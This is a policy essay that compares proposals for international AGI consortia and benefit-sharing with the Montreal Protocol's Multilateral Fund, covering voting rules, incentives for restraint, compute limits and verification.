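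The allies' power would come from the chip supply chain. In the podcast episode *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) discuss how the allies could promote safe AI by regulating that supply chain. A few companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the governments that regulate those companies could decide who gets chips and on what terms. A country that needed the chips would be a customer, with no obvious claim to a vote.

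The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects their facilities. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied the IAEA and four other security arrangements for lessons about AI. They found that such agreements use benefits to attract members but often give extra power to states with advanced technology. On the IAEA's 35-member board, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear programmes, and the wider membership elects the other 22.

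The board chooses the agency's head by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes if every member votes. The 13 advanced countries could therefore block a candidate by voting together, and so could the 22 elected members. This resembles the ozone Fund's mutual veto despite the groups' unequal sizes, though the elected members are a regional mix and not a group of recipients. Wasil and colleagues expect an AI body to need some similar balance, but they leave the details to later research.

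*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested offering access to AI in exchange for restraint. It described a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it. Countries could join and use its safe technology if they regulated AI more strictly or limited its military use. The Collaborative might also set fair prices for models, train people and build infrastructure.

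Ho and colleagues saw two problems with this offer. A country with poor internet access and few trained engineers might gain little from a powerful model, and a general-purpose system useful enough to be worth having might also be dangerous to hand out. Somebody would have to decide which technology was safe to share, but Ho and colleagues did not propose a voting rule for that decision.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of Ho and colleagues' models for the Collaborative, does divide power equally. Donors have ten votes on its board, the countries and groups that carry out its programmes have ten, and a proposal needs two-thirds of each side to pass. But Ho and colleagues cite the Global Fund as an example of a public-private partnership, not for its voting rule.

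*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 review of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, some of which would distribute benefits and access.

### One laboratory and a worldwide moratorium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory that alone could develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run, the process that creates a model, below a computation limit. The paper suggested 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud.

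The United States and China might lead the project, but any country could join by signing the treaty. Signatories would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs and check that other signatories did the same. Far fewer countries would take part in the research, because MAGIC would select its scientists for expertise and vet them for security. Most members might therefore have no access to the consortium's internal work.

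MAGIC would offer signatories benefits in two stages. It would first build narrow systems for scientific problems and share the results, which might include new medical treatments. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so signatories would have little reason to argue over their shares. Later, if MAGIC could build general-purpose systems safely, it might automate a large part of the economy. Signatories would then have to divide the profits, and a larger share for one country would leave less for the others.

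Hausenloy and colleagues want an "equitable" distribution but do not define the word or say who would apply it. The ozone treaty's promise to meet "agreed incremental costs" was nearly as vague in 1990, but the parties also created a committee with equal seats for donor and recipient states to work out what it meant. The MAGIC proposal has no such committee, and although its supporters hope smaller states could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", it does not specify how many seats or votes those states would have.

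Deciding what to release would be sensitive, as would dividing profits. MAGIC would have to check each discovery for danger before releasing it, and would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from signatory countries. Whoever did the checking could withhold a benefit on safety grounds, and signatories outside the laboratory would find that decision hard to challenge because they could not see the research behind it.

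Countries that refused to sign would lose these benefits, and MAGIC's members would stop selling them AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Members would also stop selling these to signatories that broke the rules. The restrictions resemble the ozone treaty's trade ban.

### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states halt advanced AI development, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. Since nobody could build AGI, states that joined would give up the same thing as states in control, at least on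 paper.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same figure as in MAGIC. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Countries would also have to restrict research on better training methods and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a facility open to inspection.

Accepting this ban would be a real concession for many countries. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about US$500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the banned amount of computation. At that rate, 160 H100s would take about ten weeks and cost US$5 million. A middle-income country could easily afford that, though it would also need skilled researchers, and the resulting model would be somewhat less capable than the best models of 2025.

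In return, countries that joined could keep using existing AI and buy chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join, but the draft contains no fund for poorer members. Its regular budget pays for running the agreement, and only the states on its Executive Council have to contribute.

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree on the budget and overall policy, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The table shows who would control some of the decisions that matter most to other countries.

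| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Allow a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve |
| Sell AI chips to a country that has joined | The technical body, which normally approves |
| Sell chip-making equipment to a country that has joined | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Sell either to a country that has not joined | The technical body, which normally refuses |
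| Inspect a suspected secret site | The Executive Council, by consensus |

Other countries would have some say but little power. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Each country would also have a representative in the division that interprets the research restrictions, but the United States or China could veto its decisions. The technical body would have to give those two countries everything it learned about compliance, but would have no such duty to the others.

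Under the consensus rule, either of the two leading states could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, because the inspection article does not require a Council member to recuse itself from its own case. The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, by contrast, does not let a country help write the recommendation about itself.

The Council could admit more members, and Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. Under the consensus rule, each new member would get a veto. A developing country on the Council would therefore have more blocking power than any single recipient has on the ozone Fund's committee. But the draft reserves no seat for a developing country, and the two founders would have to agree to admit one.

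Countries that stayed out would face a harsher threat than a trade ban. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, other states could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware. Members could face the same measures. A government offered chips would have to consider this threat, so its acceptance would not be good evidence that it thought the terms fair.

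### An American majority on the Intelsat model

Intelsat was an international organisation that set up and owned the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, compares an AGI project to Intelsat instead of to the more usual examples of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Forethought chose this comparison because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites. It also sees Intelsat as proof that states can build a strategically important technology together.

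The philosopher William MacAskill turned the comparison into a plan, "Intelsat for AGI", with draft treaty text. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) calls the plan closer to a work in progress than to a finished proposal. Its two main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Both aims also appear in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

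A small group of democratic countries would found the project and vote in proportion to their ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could win any simple-majority vote on its own.

The project would let "the US call the shots day to day", as Forethought puts it, and the other founders would have real influence over only a few decisions. This arrangement is meant to make the plan acceptable to the United States and avoid bureaucratic delay. MacAskill's second aim depends heavily on those few decisions, because the other founders could use them to restrain the American government.

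Countries outside the project would have to give up training the most advanced models. MacAskill wants to give them reasons to cooperate, partly to prevent racing and brinkmanship. But the plan denies equal power to America's founding partners, so it is unlikely to offer equal power to countries that only promise restraint.

### Funds that do not ask for restraint

Developing countries might also get help with AI without having to promise restraint. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference with international contributors, recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. The funds would pay for research, infrastructure and public data. Countries would also share computing power and algorithms under some controls.

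According to the report, developing countries often bear heavy compliance costs but have little effect on decisions. Its proposed remedies include duties that vary with a country's level of development, much as the ozone treaty gives recipients later deadlines. They also include hearings at which countries could review major decisions. Countries could object at these hearings but could not veto a decision.

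It models the development funds on the Global Environment Facility, where large contributors get more votes. The World Internet Conference may have chosen the facility for its experience with grants rather than for its voting rule. Even so, the report calls for more influence for developing countries but does not use the Multilateral Fund, which gave them equal votes from the start, as a model. Its main comparison of international precedents covers nuclear safety, climate, trade, health, aviation and shipping, but not ozone.

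Advisers to the UN Secretary-General have proposed a global AI fund, and the Secretary-General has reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. Voluntary contributions would be less reliable for recipients than funding under the Montreal Protocol, which gives donors at least a general duty to finance the Multilateral Fund.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that governments agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. As announced, the compact sets out principles but does not offer benefits in return for restraint.

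### Borrowing from the ozone treaty

Three of these works cite the Montreal Protocol or its institutions, but not for the Fund. Ho and colleagues mention its Scientific Assessment Panel as a possible model for an expert commission on AI. Scher and colleagues note that Congress changed US law to carry out the treaty, and they treat this as a precedent for regulating private companies.

Hausenloy and colleagues use the Montreal Protocol to show that countries can restrict a dangerous technology together. They praise the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology", but since the Kigali Amendment the parties have been cutting back HFCs too. The example therefore also shows that members need a way to change the rules when a solution turns out to be harmful. Under the Protocol, recipients have a say in those changes.

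None of this means that anyone considered giving donors and recipients equal votes in an AGI consortium, as the Fund does, and rejected the idea. The plans with detailed voting rules mostly follow arms control, where two rivals must both agree, or Intelsat, where votes reflected ownership. Their designers were trying to get the leading AI powers to join, and gave less thought to how other countries would protect their share. There are many proposals, and a lesser-known one may well include equal votes.

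The table compares the main plans with the ozone Fund.

| Plan | Who belongs | What states give up | What they receive | Who decides on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Governments and companies | Looser regulation or some military AI | Safe models, training, infrastructure | Not settled |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs, with few in the research | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Scientific results, later a share of profits | Not settled |
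| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Any state that joins | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some research, unmonitored chips | Supervised chips and existing AI | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | A few democratic founders | Frontier training outside the project | Incentives to cooperate | Founders, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States |
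| AI development funds (World Internet Conference) | States working through the UN and development banks | Nothing specific in return for the money | Money for research, infrastructure and data | Not settled |
| Multilateral Fund | All parties to the ozone treaty | Controlled chemicals, on a schedule | Agreed incremental costs | Seven donors and seven recipients |

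## Would equal votes suit an AGI consortium

Recipients vote on the ozone Fund's money because they joined the same treaty as the donors. An AGI consortium would share no such treaty with non-members unless its founders created one. Equal votes would therefore need an outer agreement signed by both founders and non-members, alongside a separate charter for the AGI project. Under the outer agreement, non-members would promise restraint, founders would promise benefits, and each group would hold seven seats on a committee.

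Governments divided the governance of nuclear energy in a similar way. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency first, and about a decade later the Non-Proliferation Treaty added the promise not to build weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the same arrangement for AI, in which a monitoring agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would reinforce each other.

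Like the nuclear powers, the founders of an AGI project would keep doing what they asked others not to do. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem because donor states gave up CFCs before recipients did. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty improved security but left lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious over time. Non-members of an AGI consortium would have the same complaint about inequality from the start.

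### Four decisions for a committee of fourteen

Under the ozone rule, any four members of one group, or any five members from either group, can block a proposal. But a veto helps only members who are content with what happens when the committee makes no decision. No government has said whether it would accept this rule for AI, so the last column of the table is inference.

| Decision | Result of a deadlock | Who benefits from the deadlock | Would founders accept equal votes? |
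|---|---|---|---|
| Share out benefits | Money stays in the fund | Founders, slightly | Probably |
| Find a breach | No finding | The accused state | Probably not |
| Set the total of benefits | No new money | Founders | Yes, since it costs them little |
| Train or release a frontier system | Depends on whether the project needs approval | Non-members if it does, founders if not | Not if it needs approval |

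**Sharing out benefits** is the closest match to what the Multilateral Fund's committee does. Members might have to choose between computing time for universities and better internet connections for clinics. Once the total to be shared is fixed, founders lose little by sharing that choice with other members, though they would want to keep dangerous technology off the list of options.

Equal votes work badly for deciding whether a state has broken the rules. If inspectors suspected that a non-member had a hidden data centre, four other non-members could block a finding, perhaps because they feared similar accusations. Four founders could likewise protect a founder that failed to pay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a better rule for suspected sites, which Wasil and colleagues describe. When one member requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters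 of the organisation's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. On a committee of fourteen, the same rule would require eleven votes to stop an inspection, so neither group could do it alone. Founders would probably like this rule for other countries' data centres but dislike it for their own laboratories.

Equal votes over total benefits would be nearly worthless to non-members if a deadlock meant no money, as the ozone Fund's recipients found in 2026. They would be worth much more if the previous budget continued until both groups agreed on a new one. Founders would resist this because it would remove their main advantage in negotiations.

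**Training or releasing a frontier system** is the most important decision and the one on which founders are least likely to compromise. If each training run needed the committee's approval, four non-members could stop the whole project. There is a decent safety argument for this, because people in those countries would share the danger but have no control over it. However, non-members could sell their approval, and a state that wanted the system released early could trade its vote too. MacAskill's plan and the superintelligence treaty would give the leading AI powers a majority or a veto, and governments that expect that much control are very unlikely to give seven outsiders a veto.

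### When would a state accept restraint?

A simple condition helps to separate what votes can change from what they cannot. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the proposals. A state gains by accepting restraint if

pB + T > V

Here B is the value of the promised benefits and p is the chance that founders deliver them. T is the harm from exclusion that the state avoids by joining, such as losing access to chips. V is the value of the AI option it gives up.

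Suppose B is 100, T is 10 and V is 60, in any unit. The state should join only if p is more than 0.5. If it thinks founders have a 40 per cent chance of delivering, joining is worth 50 and it refuses. If equal votes raise that chance to 70 per cent, joining is worth 80 and it accepts.

If founders cut B to 50, joining is worth only 60 even when delivery is certain, which does not exceed V. Equal votes can raise p, but they cannot make up for an offer this small.

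Founders could also make the offer work by raising T. If the state would lose 30 from exclusion instead of 10, a delivery chance of just over 30 per cent would be enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one way to do this, a certification scheme in which certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review also suggests sharing AI resources to attract states that are behind the frontier.

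Raising T can easily turn into coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for a deal. A state might rationally accept the deal and still be worse off than before the restrictions, so meeting the condition for signing does not make the terms fair.

B should include only what the state would not otherwise get. In 2025 Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about US$18 a month, equal to 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Subsidised access would have been valuable there. But prices were falling quickly, and many good models were free to download. If that continued, non-members would be giving up an option for something they could soon get cheaply.

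The condition leaves out one large benefit, the safety a state gains when others hold back. A small state would get most of that safety even if it stayed out, so this benefit is a weak reason for it to join. It is a much stronger reason for a state whose refusal would make the agreement collapse.

### Who has the means to build AGI?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of findings from the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up there, about 10 per cent in China, and about 18 per cent in all other countries combined.

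Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The benefits a founding government promised would therefore depend largely on private firms, and the government would probably need domestic laws to make those firms deliver.

The gap in the models themselves is much smaller. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models' scores on a broad index with those of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

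The lag is longer for some dangerous abilities. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model is about half a year behind in hacking and related skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these comparisons probably understate the gap, because laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with unreleased models.

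A country can therefore be many years behind in what it can build even if it is only months behind in what it can run. The next table applies the condition to three kinds of state. B is set at 100, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| State | V | T | Chance of delivery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No means of building AGI | 5 | 10 | None |
| Controls a key input | 60 | 10 | More than 50 per cent |
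| Rival with a frontier project | 300 | 50 | Even certain delivery is not enough |

### A state with no means of building AGI

Most governments are in this position, but some still have influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulations. Many poorer states lack even that influence.

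With V at 5 and T at 10, such a state would join even if it expected to receive nothing, so founders would not need to offer it votes in exchange for restraint. This is awkward for supporters of parity, because the states with the least power to demand a guaranteed say would be the ones that could use it most.

However, their option could become more valuable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. Donors faced a similar problem in 1990, when India and China mattered because of the CFCs they might use later. Founders that expected V to rise might offer better terms early, before restraint became harder to secure.

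### A state that controls a key input

Taiwan has the strongest position of this kind. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States has also needed help from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Such a supplier probably would not want to join a group of seven non-members. In the group it would have one vote and need three allies to block anything, whereas on its own it could delay the consortium's next data centre. A direct deal would suit it better, perhaps with founder status, guaranteed access and a security promise. It also needs votes less as a way to raise p, because it can stop supplying founders that do not pay.

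That power has limits. Founders can keep using the chips they have already bought and can pay for new factories elsewhere, though these take years to build. Taiwan also depends on American support for its security, so it would have less leverage over the United States than its share of chip production suggests. A state rich in energy would usually have less bargaining power than a chipmaker, since a consortium could build its data centres in several other places.

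### A rival with its own frontier project

China is the obvious example. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had obtained smuggled chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then, roughly a third of its total. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

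So China is far behind in computing power but only about three months behind in published models. Its government might well think it could still win, or at least avoid depending on the United States. In the table, joining is worth at most 150 to the rival, which would give up 300 to join. Doubling the benefits would raise the value of joining to 250, which is still too little.

A rival of this kind would want the other side to stop too, inspections to prove that it had, and an equal share of control over any joint project. Seats on a benefits committee would matter little to it. Scher and colleagues think an American pause on its own might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so their treaty starts with both countries.

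Sharing benefits could even intensify competition. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between rivals and encourages the weaker side to race when it would otherwise have given up. A founder should therefore be much more careful about sharing chips or models with a rival than about sharing money with a state that has no AI industry.

### Reasons to give non-members equal votes

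The best reason for equal votes is that promises of aid are hard to believe. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023, and they expect potential recipients to be sceptical of AI promises too. If non-members could block the rules for spending the money, founders could not later redefine "benefits" as discounts on their own companies' products. But the votes would protect the money only after founders had paid it in, and would not make them pay.

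Legitimacy is another reason for equal votes. States that accept limits on a powerful technology have a fair claim to help decide what they get in return, and they may be more willing to admit inspectors if they helped write the terms. The claim is weaker for any one country, which would rarely hold a seat. If ten of the United Nations' 193 members founded the consortium, the other 183 would share seven seats, and each would serve about one year in 26. Equal votes would mean little to a country without a seat unless these states had good ways to consult one another.

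Non-members also know their own needs better than founders do. Some would want computing power, others cheaper access to models, and others cash for needs unrelated to AI. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so free use of an excellent model might do little for them. Founders could learn what non-members need through surveys or an advisory panel, without giving anyone a veto. But they could easily ignore the advice, especially when their companies sell something other than what non-members ask for.

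### Reasons to refuse, and some replies

The most practical objection to equal votes is that states without a frontier developer would have weak bargaining power, since founders have little reason to share control with states that would join anyway. But these states do have some leverage, because they can undermine the restrictions. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. Founders would need careful customs officers in many such countries, and those governments could ask for something in return, though they might get money rather than votes.

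The need for secrecy is a strong objection to equal votes over the AGI project. Hausenloy and colleagues want their laboratory to be among the most secure places on Earth, with isolated computers and background checks. That would be harder if seven outside governments had votes and those governments changed over time. The objection is much weaker for a benefits fund, whose committee could decide how to spend money without seeing how a model worked. Disputes would still arise when founders refused to share a product on safety grounds. Independent experts with security clearance could review those refusals, but non-members would have to trust the experts.

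Decisions about AI need to be made faster than decisions about refrigerators did. The world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate it would increase by about 80 per cent between two meetings six months apart. A committee working at the ozone Fund's pace would be too slow to approve training runs or respond to a dangerous release. It could approve a three-year plan for schools or electricity supply, where a six-month delay would be tolerable.

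Equal voting power could also lead to deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, decides everything by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has used its position there to obstruct updates to the control lists, and that the group has no procedure for expelling a member. The Multilateral Fund's rule is better because it allows a vote, but four members of either the donor or the recipient group could still block a decision. A fund can limit the damage by continuing last year's payments during a dispute. An AGI consortium would have no equally harmless fallback in a dispute over a training run, because going ahead and stopping could both be dangerous.

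Founders could also switch some benefits off. A country that used a foreign model in its hospitals and tax offices would depend on whoever ran the servers. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could threaten to revoke access unless the country adopted certain policies. Votes would be poor protection against this, because a founder could cut off the service before the committee discussed it. Cash, power lines and trained engineers are safer benefits because the recipient keeps them. Founders could instead hand over a model's parameters, but nobody could take them back if the model proved dangerous.

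The most serious objection is that the founders could gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Non-members would give up the option to develop AGI themselves at the start, but the benefits would arrive over many years. If the consortium succeeded, its founders might become so strong that they no longer needed other states to hold back. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, recipients could still threaten not to comply years later, and donors had to take the threat seriously.

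The timing of payments can change whether the state should accept. Suppose founders promise benefits worth 100 in ten equal yearly payments, and the chance that they are still paying falls by a fifth each year, to 80 per cent for the first payment and 64 per cent for the second. The expected total is only about 36. With T at 10 and V at 60, the state should refuse. If founders pay half in advance and spread the rest over the same ten years, the expected total is about 68 and the state should accept. These figures are invented, but they suggest that early payment would help non-members more than additional votes would.

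Founders might try to reassure others by limiting what their AI systems would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could make its commitments credible, considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that governs a model's behaviour, but notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. There seems to be no good answer to the problem of an irreversible lead, and a voting rule does not solve it. States that take this prospect seriously should ask for a great deal in advance or refuse to give up their option.

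### Is AI restraint easier to check than the ozone limits?

Checking AI restraint would be easier than checking ozone controls in one respect, because few companies make advanced chips and frontier training has needed thousands of them. In most other respects it looks harder. Ozone officials add up production and trade at factories and ports. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that AI officials would have to find existing chips, move them into monitored data centres, track new ones, detect forbidden training and restrict some research. Rival governments would also have to trust the results. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write its superintelligence treaty, so the analysis starts from that plan.

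A hidden training run could also be short. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 6,600 H100s would reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two days. Those chips would provide only 1 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. The smuggled chips have many owners, and a secret project would still need data, engineers and fast connections between the chips, but annual inspections could easily miss the run.

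Measuring stations in other countries detected the illegal CFC-11 that drifted from eastern China. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, but large data centres use a lot of electricity, and Barnett suggests finding them by combining satellite images, power records and supply-chain documents. Military sites would be the hardest to check, since states may refuse to admit inspectors even when they have nothing to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union set a hopeful precedent by accepting intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

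Other weapons treaties are less encouraging. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff after it joined the treaty banning such weapons. That treaty had no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues report that the programme's scale became known only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

A fixed AI limit would also become looser over time, so someone would have to keep lowering it. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need about a twenty-seventh of that after three years. If lowering the limit required equal votes, four members of either group could preserve one that no longer worked.

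Officials could dismantle a CFC plant and check that it was gone, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. The parameters of leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett calls proving that every copy is gone an unsolved problem. A state could therefore delete a dangerous system it had trained and still fail to convince other states that it had done so.

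Restrictions on research could also reduce the benefits available to share. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends stopping the spread of AI systems that could automate forbidden research, and securing the algorithms and data that developers already have. Non-members might want these among the most. A fund that shared advanced models freely could therefore weaken the agreement under which it was financed.

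### Equal votes over the money, not the machine

The most defensible version would therefore keep the benefits fund separate from the AGI project. This design is inferred from the ozone record and the AI evidence, and no government has proposed it. Every state could join the outer agreement. Founders and non-members would hold seven seats each on the fund's committee, and each group would choose its own representatives. The ozone fund's voting rule would apply to decisions on types of benefit, grant conditions and the choice of projects.

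Founders would commit resources before non-members gave up anything important. They could pay several years of funding to an independent trustee, then add a fixed share of AI revenue under a published formula. Alternatively, Dennis and colleagues discuss having a public body or a group of governments buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The payments would grow if the companies did. Founders would still have to place the shares where they could not easily take them back, since a government can change its laws or freeze assets on its territory.

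The committee would have no power to reduce the agreed total. If it could not agree on how to spend the money, grants would continue under the previous year's rules. Non-members could then veto a spending plan without losing their grants. The fund could begin with internet connections, electricity and narrow tools for health or farming, which carry less risk than general-purpose models.

A separate technical body would look for breaches, and its inspections would go ahead unless a large majority drawn from both groups voted to stop them. It would check founders' payments as well as non-members' data centres. Non-members would accept restraints in stages, matched to the money they had already received, and could suspend later stages if founders stopped paying. This would give them some of the protection that Article 5 gives recipient states under the Montreal Protocol, though the right to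 resume would help them little if the founders were already far ahead.

The AGI project would have its own rules, under which founders would decide on training, security and release, preferably with strong checks on one another. Non-members could receive safety warnings and send cleared experts to review the evidence, but four of them could not stop a training run. Many would rightly find this unsatisfactory, because the founders would still control the largest risks.

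This version might attract states with little prospect of building AGI, and it would give them more than most current proposals do. Chip suppliers would probably negotiate separately. A rival with its own frontier project would still need an agreement about the project itself, because even a generous fund would not compensate it for falling permanently behind.
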